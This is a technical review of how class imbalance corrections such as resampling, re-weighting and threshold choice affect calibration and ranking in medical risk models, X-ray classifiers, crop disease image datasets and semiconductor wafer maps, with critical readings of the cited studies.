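Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements to get a logit. Their case study used data from 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of the women. The model used each woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and its number of papillary structures (small projections).

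AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling. At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on the original data found only 31% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Either balancing the data or lowering the original model's threshold to the training base rate of 0.192 raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% and reduced specificity to between 74% and 78%.

The models differed in their predicted probabilities, which were too high after resampling. The calibration intercept is the constant that must be added to every logit to make the predicted risks match the observed outcomes, so a negative value means the risks were too high. It was 0.06 for the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after resampling. Losing the offset for a base rate of 19.2% should give an intercept of about −1.44, which accounts for nearly all of the error.

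Inflated risk estimates can lead to unnecessary surgery. Suppose a clinic refers women for an operation when their estimated risk of cancer is at least 30%. By the formula above, a balanced model gives a score of 0.30 to a woman whose real risk is about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues evaluated the models by net benefit, which counts the cancers found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the harm the threshold implies. At thresholds of 0.3 and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so using them was worse than referring nobody.

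The team then simulated 24 situations with different base rates, sample sizes and numbers of measurements. Resampling never raised the median AUROC above the level reached with the original data, and undersampling often lowered it. In the hardest case, with 1% of 2,500 patients sick and 24 measurements each, undersampling left about 25 sick and 25 healthy patients, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge.

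Resampling is meant for flexible models, so logistic regression is a weak test of it. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including random forests, which average many decision trees, and support vector machines, which find the widest gap between classes. Balancing again inflated the predicted risk in almost every case, but its effect on ranking depended on the algorithm. At a base rate of 2%, every form of resampling improved the AUROC of random forests and support vector machines but lowered that of XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

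Simulated data may be cleaner than real patient records, so Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained 15 models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, in several cases with help from the original developers. They changed only the class ratio of the training data. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. Brier scores rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. For a logistic regression that predicted coronary artery disease, oversampling raised the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201, about twice the 0.099 that comes from always predicting the base rate.

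Their published calibration intercepts make it possible to check how much of the damage comes from the missing offset. The third column shows the intercept that balancing should produce if it only removes the offset.

| Outcome and model | Base rate | Expected | Original data | Undersampled | Oversampled | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
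| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | 0.20 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

AutoGluon is a program that tries and combines many kinds of model. Undersampling shifted every model's estimates by roughly the expected amount. Oversampling and SMOTE did the same for logistic regression but shifted the estimates of some more flexible models much less, probably because a flexible model can memorize repeated patients without raising its estimates for anyone else. Re-weighting can lose its effect in deep networks in the same way.

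Some of the paper's details may be wrong. A model of cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 on data described as original. Balancing the classes would produce about that value, so the model's builders may already have weighted them. The text also gives the typical fall in average precision as 0.1 for undersampling and oversampling, but the table shows falls of about 0.01. Neither problem changes the main result, which holds in most of the individual comparisons. The neural network, the closest of these models to an image classifier, had an AUROC of 0.83 without resampling, 0.82 with random resampling and 0.80 with SMOTE.

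### Recalibration after resampling

Carriero and colleagues conclude that recalibration could not always undo the harm from resampling. They added one constant to every logit, which is like Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1. This brought the intercepts to zero and made the Brier scores of all the models comparable, but it could not change the slopes, and oversampling and SMOTE had made many scores too extreme. Full Platt scaling also fits the slope, which would have corrected some of this, so it might have done better. Their conclusion therefore applies only to one simple method of recalibration.

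For random undersampling, the formula and a fitted constant work about equally well. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues fitted the constant on the original, unbalanced training data. This brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03 for all three kinds of resampling, except in the case where logistic regression had failed.

The formula is riskier after SMOTE, or after oversampling with a flexible model. In the table, SMOTE shifted the logits of the XGBoost model of undiagnosed diabetes by much less than the expected 3.18, so subtracting 3.18 would leave the predicted odds about four times too low. Fitting the correction on held-out patients with the real base rate avoids this error because it measures the actual shift.

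Recalibration removes the main objection to resampling, but van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that doing both is worth the effort only if the resampled model ranks patients better than one trained on the original data.

### When resampling improves the ranking

Resampling sometimes improves AUROC. In the largest dataset of Andersen and colleagues, a random forest predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million intensive care measurements, 1.85% of them low. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, consistent with simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which random forests also gained. But average precision fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the ranking did not improve among the cases the model scored as highest risk, which are the ones that would set off a hospital's alarms.

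In a 2019 benchmark described by Intharah and colleagues, Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. On average, plain SMOTE raised the AUROC of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900 and that of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. These gains are large, but the benchmark included no strong ensemble of trees. In their own comparison on 110 datasets, Intharah and colleagues found no reliable difference in AUROC between SMOTE and no resampling for random forests or gradient boosting. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* is more favourable to SMOTE and concludes that its gains in discrimination are usually worth a small loss of calibration, even in ensembles of trees. It considers undersampling dangerous at high imbalance, mainly because so few examples remain.

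The choice of measure explains much of SMOTE's good reputation. In the comparison by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of dataset-model pairs when measured by G-mean, the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. It won in 49.7% of pairs by AUROC and only 34.3% by average precision. G-mean depends on the classification threshold, and SMOTE moves scores across it. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE by about 0.04 in G-mean.

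Their review also covered 71 experimental studies of methods for imbalanced data, most of them about SMOTE and related methods. A search of the full texts found no study that evaluated a method with a calibration measure, such as a Brier score, calibration error or a reliability diagram. Only three studies compared their method with moving the threshold. In 68 of the 69 studies that proposed a method, the researchers ranked their own best overall. The favourable literature is therefore large but contains almost no tests of the points in dispute.

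*Implications of resampling data*, a case study of hospital readmissions in urology, found that balancing the data made the model overestimate risks. It argues that such a poorly calibrated model can still be useful if a clinic only needs to pick out patients at very low or very high risk. That is reasonable if the model ranks patients well, though the clinic would still have to choose its cut-offs on real patients.

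### Bone X-rays

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent argument for rebalancing. They accept that resampling does not improve logistic regression on tabular data, but they report that oversampling and re-weighting consistently help powerful models, and they recommend both. They tested these methods on intensive care records, sentences about drug side effects, and MURA, a public collection of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays that radiologists have marked normal or abnormal.

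The researchers discarded abnormal X-rays until the training set had 19,741 normal and 3,948 abnormal images, a ratio of 5 to 1. They trained DenseNet-169, a convolutional network, and DINOv2, a newer design pretrained on unlabelled photographs, five times with each method. For each method, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on validation images. This is better than comparing methods at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where a method could look better just by shifting all the scores.

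One of the methods, direct F1 optimization, trains the network on a smooth approximation of the F1 score instead of cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues left SMOTE out of the image tests because its interpolation does not suit images. The ± figures give the spread between runs.

| Training method | DenseNet F1 | DenseNet average precision | DINOv2 F1 | DINOv2 average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
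| Original data | 0.750 ± 0.010 | 0.876 ± 0.003 | 0.725 ± 0.012 | 0.870 ± 0.005 |
| Oversampling | 0.755 ± 0.014 | 0.871 ± 0.003 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.863 ± 0.004 |
| Re-weighting | 0.741 ± 0.014 | 0.870 ± 0.007 | 0.727 ± 0.023 | 0.868 ± 0.004 |
| Undersampling | 0.723 ± 0.009 | 0.855 ± 0.016 | 0.714 ± 0.012 | 0.858 ± 0.006 |
| Direct F1 optimization | 0.734 ± 0.017 | 0.872 ± 0.004 | 0.733 ± 0.005 | 0.806 ± 0.004 |

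Oversampling raised DenseNet's F1 by 0.005, half the spread between runs on the original data. If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.008, so a gain of 0.005 could easily be due to chance. Re-weighting lowered DenseNet's F1 by 0.009 and raised DINOv2's by 0.002, and both changes could also be due to chance. The results in the table don't support recommending either method for X-rays.

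The evidence for the losses is stronger. Undersampling, which discarded 80% of the normal X-rays, lowered DenseNet's F1 by 0.027, more than four standard errors. Oversampling lowered average precision by 0.005 in one network and 0.007 in the other. These drops are small, but each is more than twice its standard error. No method had higher average precision than training on the original data.

Direct F1 optimization made the largest difference. It raised DINOv2's F1 by 0.008, which may be chance, but it also cut average precision from 0.870 to 0.806, a drop too large to be chance. F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each image falls, so training on it does little to make the network rank the images on either side correctly. A hospital that later wanted a different threshold would therefore have a worse classifier.

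The evidence for the recommendation is somewhat stronger outside images. On the sentences about side effects, oversampling raised the F1 of the language model BERT from 0.743 to 0.780, each with a spread of about 0.03. On the intensive care records, re-weighting raised a random forest's F1 from 0.755 to 0.770. But oversampling lowered average precision every time across the five models that Chen and colleagues count as powerful. They did not measure calibration, so they cannot answer the critics' main objection.

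### A test set that does not match its description

Chen and colleagues give the MURA test set as 1,667 normal and 333 abnormal images, also a ratio of 5 to 1. Their results do not fit that ratio. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of positives and negatives:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

Solving for p, the share of positives, with DenseNet's results on the original data gives

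p = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity) = (0.933 − 0.795) / (0.933 − 0.644) = 0.138 / 0.289 = 0.48

DINOv2's results also imply that 48% of the test images were positive. The reported precision of 0.898 supports this, because a sensitivity of 0.644 and a specificity of 0.933 would give a precision of 0.90 with 48% positives. With 17% positives, precision would be only 0.66 and accuracy 0.89. The test set must have been almost balanced, perhaps because the team removed abnormal images from the training and validation sets but not from the test set.

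Random ranking would give an average precision of 0.48 on this test set, compared with 0.17 at a ratio of 5 to 1, so 0.876 is less impressive than it looks. At 5 to 1, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an F1 of about 0.65 instead of 0.75. The thresholds were also chosen on validation images with a stated ratio of 5 to 1, so they were probably too high for a balanced test set. That would explain why the networks missed over a third of the abnormal X-rays but rarely raised a false alarm. The methods can still be compared with each other because they were all tested on the same images. But the comparison is weak evidence about severe imbalance, because 5 to 1 is mild and nearly 4,000 positives is plenty.

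### Why re-weighting can fade

Re-weighting can also lose its effect as a deep network trains. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but after enough further training, most of the weights they tried gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted networks.

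The reason lies in how cross-entropy behaves once a network classifies every training image correctly. The loss for a positive with a large logit z is close to e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))

A weight of 19 therefore has the same effect as lowering the logit by 2.94, which is a large change for a logit of 1. But a network that separates its training images perfectly can keep lowering the loss by making all its logits larger, and by the time they reach 30, a difference of 2.94 hardly matters. The boundary between the classes then depends mainly on which training images lie closest to it, and weighting an image does not change where that image lies. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, using the theory of which boundary gradient descent finds when many fit the data.

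Class weights still matter if anything prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights inside the network, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The L2 result troubled them because the strength of the class weighting then depends on the regularization setting, which people choose for other reasons. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that stopping training early also preserves some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports consistent results from repeating the experiments, including some on CIFAR-10 photographs with classes of unequal size.

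This may be why re-weighting helped Wang and colleagues with chest X-rays in 2017 but had no measurable effect on bone X-rays. Labels from radiologists' reports contain many errors, which makes a perfect fit harder. But the bone X-ray networks may not have fitted their training data perfectly either, since Chen and colleagues selected models by their loss on validation images. Fading is therefore only one possible explanation. Weighting may instead have only shifted the networks' scores, and tuning the thresholds would have hidden that shift.

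Repeating a positive example 19 times adds as much to the total loss as giving it a weight of 19, so the effect of oversampling should fade as the effect of weighting does. The effect of undersampling should last, because it removes images that would otherwise help determine the boundary.

### Oversampling before the split

If researchers oversample before splitting their data into training and test sets, copies of the same patient can end up in both. Suppose there are four healthy patients for each sick one, so balancing the data leaves four copies of each sick patient's record. The records are then divided at random into five parts, four for training and one for testing. A sick patient's record in the test part has no copy in the training data only if the other three copies landed in the test part too, and the probability of that is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The model can classify the other 99% from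 memory. SMOTE has a similar effect because it creates artificial patients on lines that start from real patients, some of whom later end up in the test set.

Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured how much oversampling before the split inflates AUROC. The study used 15 datasets from radiomics, a field that converts medical scans into tables of measurements such as tumour shape and texture. In each dataset, the larger class had at most four patients for every one in the smaller class. Oversampling before the split inflated AUROC by up to 0.34. In a simulation with random outcomes, where no model can truly do better than 0.5, it produced AUROCs of up to 0.90. As a rule of thumb, the inflation grew by about 0.10 each time the ratio of the larger class to the smaller rose by one. Undersampling before the split inflated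 AUROC by at most 0.04, since it creates no copies.

Demircioğlu applied these findings to published work. One team had oversampled before splitting the data and reported an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists could not see on CT scans. He estimates the true value at 0.65 to 0.70. Another team predicted lung metastases in thyroid cancer from 9,738 patients, 212 of whom had them, and reported 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. Leakage probably explains most of that gap.

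Estimates vary on how common the mistake is. Demircioğlu found likely cases in 5 of 34 radiomics papers from 2023. Intharah and colleagues randomly sampled 300 applications of SMOTE from all fields and estimated that 37% resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. Of the 71 experimental studies in their review, only 34 made clear that they had resampled the training data alone.

The remedy is to split first and resample only the training part, leaving the validation and test images at their real base rate.

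## Healthy leaves in crop disease datasets

Researchers need to know the real base rate of disease to match it in a test set. They can seldom estimate it from crop photographs, because the people who collect them look for sick plants. Most public collections contain more diseased leaves than healthy ones, so a classifier trained on them should lean towards finding disease. In a working field, healthy leaves usually outnumber diseased ones.

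### How many images are healthy

PlantVillage, the most widely used collection, has about 54,300 photographs of single leaves from 14 crops. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) cites a survey in which 67 of 160 studies used it. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026) lists the class counts of PlantVillage and several other collections. Among these, PlantDoc consists mostly of pictures from the internet, NZDL of smartphone photographs from New Zealand fruit growers' fields, and FieldPlant of photographs from plantations in Cameroon.

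Two collections cover cassava, a starchy root crop. *iCassava 2019 Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Challenge* (2019) describes the earlier one, and *An explainable hybrid feature aggregation network with residual inception positional encoding attention* gives counts for the larger one, hosted on the contest website Kaggle. Two other teams photographed stretches of field. Wieme, Leroux and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-high-resolution UAV-imaging and supervised deep learning*, flew a drone over potatoes. Deng, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Macro Disease Index of Wheat Stripe Rust Based on Segformer*, photographed wheat with a camera held no more than a metre above it. The shares below are calculated from the published counts.

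| Collection | Unit | Number | Healthy | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | Leaf photographs | 54,309 | 27.8% | Citrus greening, 10.1% |
| PlantDoc | Photographs | 2,566 | 33.1% | Corn leaf blight, 7.5% |
| NZDL | Photographs | 3,545 | 41.8% | Kiwi leaf canker, 9.0% |
| FieldPlant | Marked leaves | 8,629 | 10.1% | Tomato brown spots, 22.9% |
| Cassava, 2019 | Photographs | 9,430 | 5.6% | Mosaic disease, 47.0% |
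| Cassava, Kaggle | Photographs | 21,397 | 12.0% | Mosaic disease, 61.5% |
| Potato drone flights, 2022 | Photographs | 2,453 | 91.6% (outside infected plots) | Healthy |
| Wheat with stripe rust | Leaf area in 25,530 tiles | – | 89.5% | Healthy |

Healthy plants are the majority only in the last two rows, where the camera recorded whatever was growing on a piece of ground. In an eight-class soybean collection that Hilal and colleagues list, healthy is the largest class but makes up only 17% of the images. Healthy leaves can seem more dominant when they are compared with a single rare disease. For example, *A lightweight deep convolutional neural network development for soybean leaf disease recognition* reports a serious imbalance of 1,469 healthy leaves to 436 with bacterial blight.

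Nearly half of PlantVillage's healthy images (46%) show blueberry, raspberry or soybean leaves, and the dataset has no diseased images of these crops. It has no healthy images of orange or squash leaves. For these five crops, a network can give the right answer by recognizing the plant. In the other nine crops, 20% of the images are healthy.

### Apples and potatoes in PlantVillage

Crop classifiers usually choose among several classes instead of answering yes or no. The network scores each class and the program picks the class with the highest score, so there is no threshold to set. The base-rate offset between any two classes is the logarithm of the ratio of their counts.

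PlantVillage has 1,645 images of healthy apple leaves, 630 of apple leaves with scab, 621 with black rot and 276 with cedar apple rust, so 52% of its apple images are of healthy leaves. For potatoes, it has 1,000 images of leaves with early blight, 1,000 with late blight and only 152 of healthy leaves, or 7%. An ideal network trained on these images would label an apple leaf as rust rather than healthy only if the leaf's appearance were more than 6.0 times as likely with rust as in a healthy leaf. It would label a potato leaf as healthy rather than early blight only if the leaf's appearance were more than 6.6 times as likely in a healthy leaf as with early blight. The network should therefore label ambiguous apple leaves as healthy and ambiguous potato leaves as diseased.

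Few PlantVillage leaves are ambiguous, so the effect hardly shows on its own test images. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) reached an F-score of 98.9% on those images. They averaged over all classes, so their result can't confirm the contrast between apples and potatoes, which remains a prediction from Bayes' rule.

The offset should matter more in a field, where the evidence is weaker and disease has a different base rate. If 5% of leaves there are diseased, the odds of disease are 1 to 19, compared with 2,000 to 152 in the potato training data. A network calibrated on PlantVillage would therefore overstate the odds by a factor of 250. If it gave a potato leaf a 50% chance of blight, the real chance would be about 0.4%. For apples, the odds would be about 18 times too high.

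When healthy plants are the minority, re-weighting by class frequency makes errors on them count for more. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) used weights of 1.37 for damaged crops and 3.70 for healthy ones, which correspond to shares of 73% and 27%. On their own, these weights would make the network more likely to classify a damaged crop as healthy, so the system must also meet a minimum sensitivity for damage.

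### Cassava and the pull towards mosaic disease

In the Kaggle collection, mosaic images outnumber healthy ones by 5.1 to 1 and bacterial blight images by 12.1 to 1. If a leaf's appearance is four times as likely in a healthy plant as in one with mosaic disease, an ideal network trained on this collection would still give mosaic a probability of 56% and healthy 44%. In a garden where healthy plants and plants with mosaic disease are equally common, the same leaf would have an 80% chance of being healthy.

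This bias causes false alarms and also leads classifiers to mistake one disease for another. If a grower only wants to know whether a plant is sick, calling bacterial blight "mosaic" is correct, so sensitivity to disease in general can look excellent even when the diagnosis is wrong. *Pseudo high-frequency boosts the generalization of a convolutional neural network* warns that performance may favour the largest class. It also reports finding images of fruit and magazine covers among the supposed leaves, so wrong labels could cause some of the errors.

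The mosaic share may be a poor measure of how common the disease is. According to *Automatic cassava disease recognition using object segmentation and progressive learning*, most of the pictures came from growers photographing their own gardens, and a grower has more reason to photograph a sick plant than a healthy one. From the 2019 collection to the Kaggle collection, the mosaic share rose from 47% to 61.5% and the healthy share doubled. A classifier for a particular district would need a correction for each class, based on a local survey.

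### Field photographs and drone tiles

Wieme and colleagues deliberately infected four 12-square-metre plots in an 800-square-metre potato field, or 6% of its area. In 2022, 8.4% of their drone photographs came from those plots, and parts of the plots still looked healthy. Cutting each photograph into about 620 square patches increases the share of healthy examples, because a photograph with a lesion in only one patch counts as diseased, but 99.8% of its patches show no lesion.

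Early in an outbreak, few plants are infected and their symptoms are faint, so the evidence is weakest when the offset against disease is largest. Faint symptoms make disease harder to detect even without the offset. In *Early Detection of Pepper Wilt Disease*, Je, Kang and colleagues (2026) used drone images to predict which pepper plants would be sick a month later, with nearly equal numbers of sick and healthy plants. The model found 17 of 20 sick plants from June images and all 20 from July images. The class ratio can't explain that difference, though a difference of three plants could easily be chance.

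Researchers often remove the skew before training. Wieme and colleagues took up to 75% of their selected photographs from infected plots, and 44% of their 14,057 labelled patches show disease. *Plantation Monitoring Using Drone Images* (2025) marked 9,534 trees as good, stunted or dead, then kept 1,206 of each.

The potato network, trained on patches from 2019 to 2021, found 91% of the diseased patches from 2022 and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. (The paper's abstract gives 0.93 as the F-score, but in its results 0.93 is the accuracy and the F-score is 0.89.) A third of the test patches were diseased, so the precision was about 0.86. If only 5% were diseased, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.41 and about 22,000 false alarms per flight, since an average flight produces about 327,000 patches.

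Wieme and colleagues handle this by averaging the scores of neighbouring patches into a map, so that scattered false alarms fade and infected plots appear as blocks of high scores. All four infected plots were visible on the map five days after infection. The map from the last flight also showed disease outside these plots, which an inspection confirmed. The error rates for single patches are probably optimistic, because the team selected sharp, well-lit patches and dropped the 38% on which the labellers did not agree sufficiently.

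The team also varied the diseased share of the training patches from 0% to 100%. Accuracy fell mainly when the share was below 20% or above 75%. The natural share in this field was well below 20%, so training on unselected patches would probably have lowered accuracy. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the threshold or the ranking caused the drop.

### Re-weighting and resampling on wheat rust

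Deng and colleagues trained on images much closer to field proportions. Their network labels every pixel as rust, healthy leaf or background, and only 5.7% of the pixels in their collection are rust. On the original data, their best network had an F-score of 72.6% for rust.

Changing the loss function raised this by at most 1.2 points. The team also weighted rust pixels up to ten times as heavily as others, but judged re-weighting ineffective. They then added 18,000 rotated, zoomed or warped copies of tiles in which rust covered more than 30% of the area. This raised the rust share to 17.9% and the F-score to 86.6%. Discarding tiles without rust also helped.

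The base-rate offset probably does not explain the 14-point gain. Adding the copies multiplied the odds of rust by 3.6, which shifted the offset as much as a weight of 3.6 would have, and 3.6 is well within the range of weights that achieved little. The altered copies may have shown the network more forms of rust, or the larger dataset may have given it more training.

The test may also have become easier. Deng and colleagues write that they split the original tiles before adding copies, but also that they divided every dataset into training, validation and test parts. If the test tiles also had 17.9% rust, the F-score would rise from about 73% to 81% even if the network had not improved, assuming equal precision and sensitivity at the start. Tiles from one photograph could also be in both the training and test sets. Better evidence comes from 70 whole photographs that the team kept apart.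 The network trained with the copies estimated disease severity best on these, with an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), so at least part of the gain seems real.

Changing the loss apparently helped more in *AI driven multi modal deep learning system for wheat disease detection*, where the largest class had 5.5 times as many images as the smallest. Focal loss raised sensitivity to stem fly, a pest that was rare in the dataset, from under 0.45 to 0.71. That increase could just mean that the network predicted stem fly more often, whether or not it was present. There is little evidence on remedies for crop images, and none of these comparisons tested the remedies against a tuned threshold.

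### Why laboratory classifiers fail in the field

*Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (2022) reports that the dataset's photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and used a single camera. When Nalwanga and colleagues trained a network on PlantVillage and tested it on PlantDoc, its F-score for diseases fell from 98.9% to 11.5%.

The share of healthy images can't be the main cause, because it is similar in the two collections (28% and 33%). The network's F-score for identifying the crop also fell, from 99.4% to 23.3%, and a bias towards or against "healthy" would not make it mistake a grape leaf for an apple leaf. The network was a ResNet-18, a small design from 2015, trained with its early layers frozen, so newer networks may do better.

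Class imbalance may still have contributed. Nalwanga and colleagues balanced the classes by sampling and also weighted the loss by inverse frequency. If both corrections used the full class ratio, together they turned a 6.6 to 1 imbalance against healthy potato leaves into a 6.6 to 1 imbalance in favour of healthy leaves.

Training on PlantVillage, PlantDoc and four other collections together raised the score on PlantDoc to 37.9%, which the team presents as a partial recovery. But a network trained on PlantDoc alone scored 57.4%, so adding more than 100,000 images from the other collections lowered the PlantDoc score by 19.5 percentage points.

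*Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* (Wang and Choi, 2026) used 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal images for each of three strawberry disorders, so class ratio could not bias the result. File names showed which plant and greenhouse each image came from, and each greenhouse's images were either all normal or all abnormal. A network could therefore score well by recognizing the greenhouse. Wang and Choi trained the same networks with three ways of splitting the images and measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

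| Disorder and network | Random split | No shared plants | No shared greenhouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipburn, the team's network | 0.959 | 0.900 | 0.815 |
| Tipburn, EfficientNetV2 | 0.947 | 0.908 | 0.878 |
| Phytophthora blight, the team's network | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.821 |
| Phytophthora blight, EfficientNetV2 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.966 |
| Fusarium wilt, the team's network | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.972 |
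| Fusarium wilt, EfficientNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.988 |

Scores fell in every row while the classes stayed balanced. The size of the fall is uncertain because each figure comes from one random seed and the two networks differ widely on Phytophthora blight. The tipburn data are also balanced by image but not by plant, since the 1,000 tipburn images show only 33 plants and the normal images show 132. Those 33 plants may be too few to show the disorder's full range.

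Most drone studies can't separate these causes. *UAV-based disease and pest detection using AI* (Eeckhout, Spanoghe and Maes, 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that only 10% had tested a model on fully independent data. Nearly half took all their data from one flight over one field.

A classifier can have high sensitivity on new images because it calls too many leaves diseased. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) reports that a leaf-health classifier detected 324 of 336 diseased leaves (96.4%) in images from outside PlantVillage. Those images included no healthy leaves, so the false alarm rate is unknown, as the paper notes, and a program that called every leaf diseased would have scored 100%. Diseased leaves made up 70% of the classifier's own validation images, so a bias toward calling leaves diseased is plausible.

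### Missed outbreaks and needless spraying

Published figures on crop disease losses are mostly regional or global totals. Deng and colleagues cite estimates that stripe rust destroys at least 5.47 million tonnes of wheat a year worldwide, and that China lost 6 million tonnes in the 1950 epidemic and 0.85 million in the 2002 epidemic. These totals don't measure the loss from overlooking one infected patch. In seed potatoes, a few infected plants can lead to a large loss. Polder, Blok and colleagues (2019) note in *Potato Virus Y Detection in Seed Potatoes Using Deep Learning* that inspectors may downgrade or reject an entire lot when they find virus in the field.

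None of these sources gives the cost of a needless treatment, which is needed to set a threshold, but the potato results allow a break-even calculation. Farmers now protect potatoes from this fungus by spraying entire fields as a precaution, so a false alarm wastes no more than current practice does. If 50 of 1,000 patches were diseased, the drone classifier would flag 112 patches for spraying and miss 4.5 diseased ones on average. Spraying everything would treat 888 more patches and miss none. Targeted spraying is therefore cheaper only if the damage from a missed patch costs less than about 200 patch treatments.

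The real limit is probably lower. Each patch is only about 8 cm wide, so a sprayer would have to treat a larger area around every alarm, which reduces the saving. A missed infection can also spread to nearby patches. Stripe rust spores travel long distances, so overlooking one infected patch could cost far more than the spray saved by skipping it.

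## Wafer inspection, where most maps show no defect pattern

Chip factories test every wafer they make, whereas growers mostly photograph plants that look sick. A wafer is a disc of silicon that carries many identical chips, called dies. A tester checks each die electrically, and a wafer map shows the results as a small image. Each pixel is 0 outside the wafer, 1 for a working die and 2 for a failed one (Tolani, 2026, *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*).

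WM-811K is the standard public collection of wafer maps. According to *Advanced Clustering Framework for Semiconductor Image Analytics Integrating Deep TDA* (2025), it holds 811,457 maps from 46,393 production lots (batches of wafers processed together). Experts labelled 172,950 of the maps as one of eight defect patterns or "none". A map labelled "none" can still contain failed dies if they form no systematic pattern. Nobody reviewed the rest, so the share of "none" in the factory may differ from the share among the labelled maps.

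The defect pattern helps engineers find the faulty process. The causes below come from *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield* (2026) and Shin and Yoo's *Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks for Semiconductor Wafer Bin Map Classification* (2023). The counts also come from Shin and Yoo.

| Label | Possible cause | Maps | Share | "None" maps for each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
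| Center | Irregular radio-frequency power or liquid flow | 4,294 | 2.5% | 34 |
| Donut | Uneven etching | 555 | 0.32% | 266 |
| Edge-Loc (part of the edge) | Uneven heating or impurities from a valve | 5,189 | 3.0% | 28 |
| Edge-Ring (the whole edge) | Poor temperature control | 9,680 | 5.6% | 15 |
| Loc (a cluster elsewhere) | Dust particles | 3,593 | 2.1% | 41 |
| Near-full | Damage to the light-sensitive coating | 149 | 0.09% | 989 |
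| Random | A fault early in the process | 866 | 0.50% | 170 |
| Scratch | Damage from robots, handling or polishing | 1,193 | 0.69% | 124 |
| None | – | 147,431 | 85.2% | – |

A program that always answers "none" is 85.2% accurate, but its macro-F1, the F-score averaged over the nine classes with equal weight, is only 0.10. The last column of the table gives the base-rate offset as a ratio. For "Scratch" the ratio is 124 to 1, so an ideal network would choose "Scratch" over "none" only if the evidence favored "Scratch" by more than that.

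### Which defects the network misses

*A hybrid system for detecting semiconductor wafer defects using modified MobileNet* reports results for each class, including "none". Of the 55,143 maps used, 66.6% were "none". The baseline was MobileNet, a small network, and the last column shows results for the same network after training on a balanced selection of maps. Wafer researchers usually call sensitivity "recall".

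| Label | Sensitivity | Precision | Times the network gave this label per 100 real cases | Sensitivity after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 0.975 | 0.931 | 105 | 0.968 |
| Donut | 0.536 | 0.936 | 57 | 0.834 |
| Edge-Loc | 0.795 | 0.891 | 89 | 0.925 |
| Edge-Ring | 0.990 | 0.988 | 100 | 0.963 |
| Loc | 0.657 | 0.700 | 94 | 0.740 |
| Near-full | 0.985 | 0.985 | 100 | 0.937 |
| Random | 0.754 | 0.958 | 79 | 0.904 |
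| Scratch | 0.506 | 0.432 | 117 | 0.606 |
| None | 0.987 | 0.980 | 101 | 0.962 |

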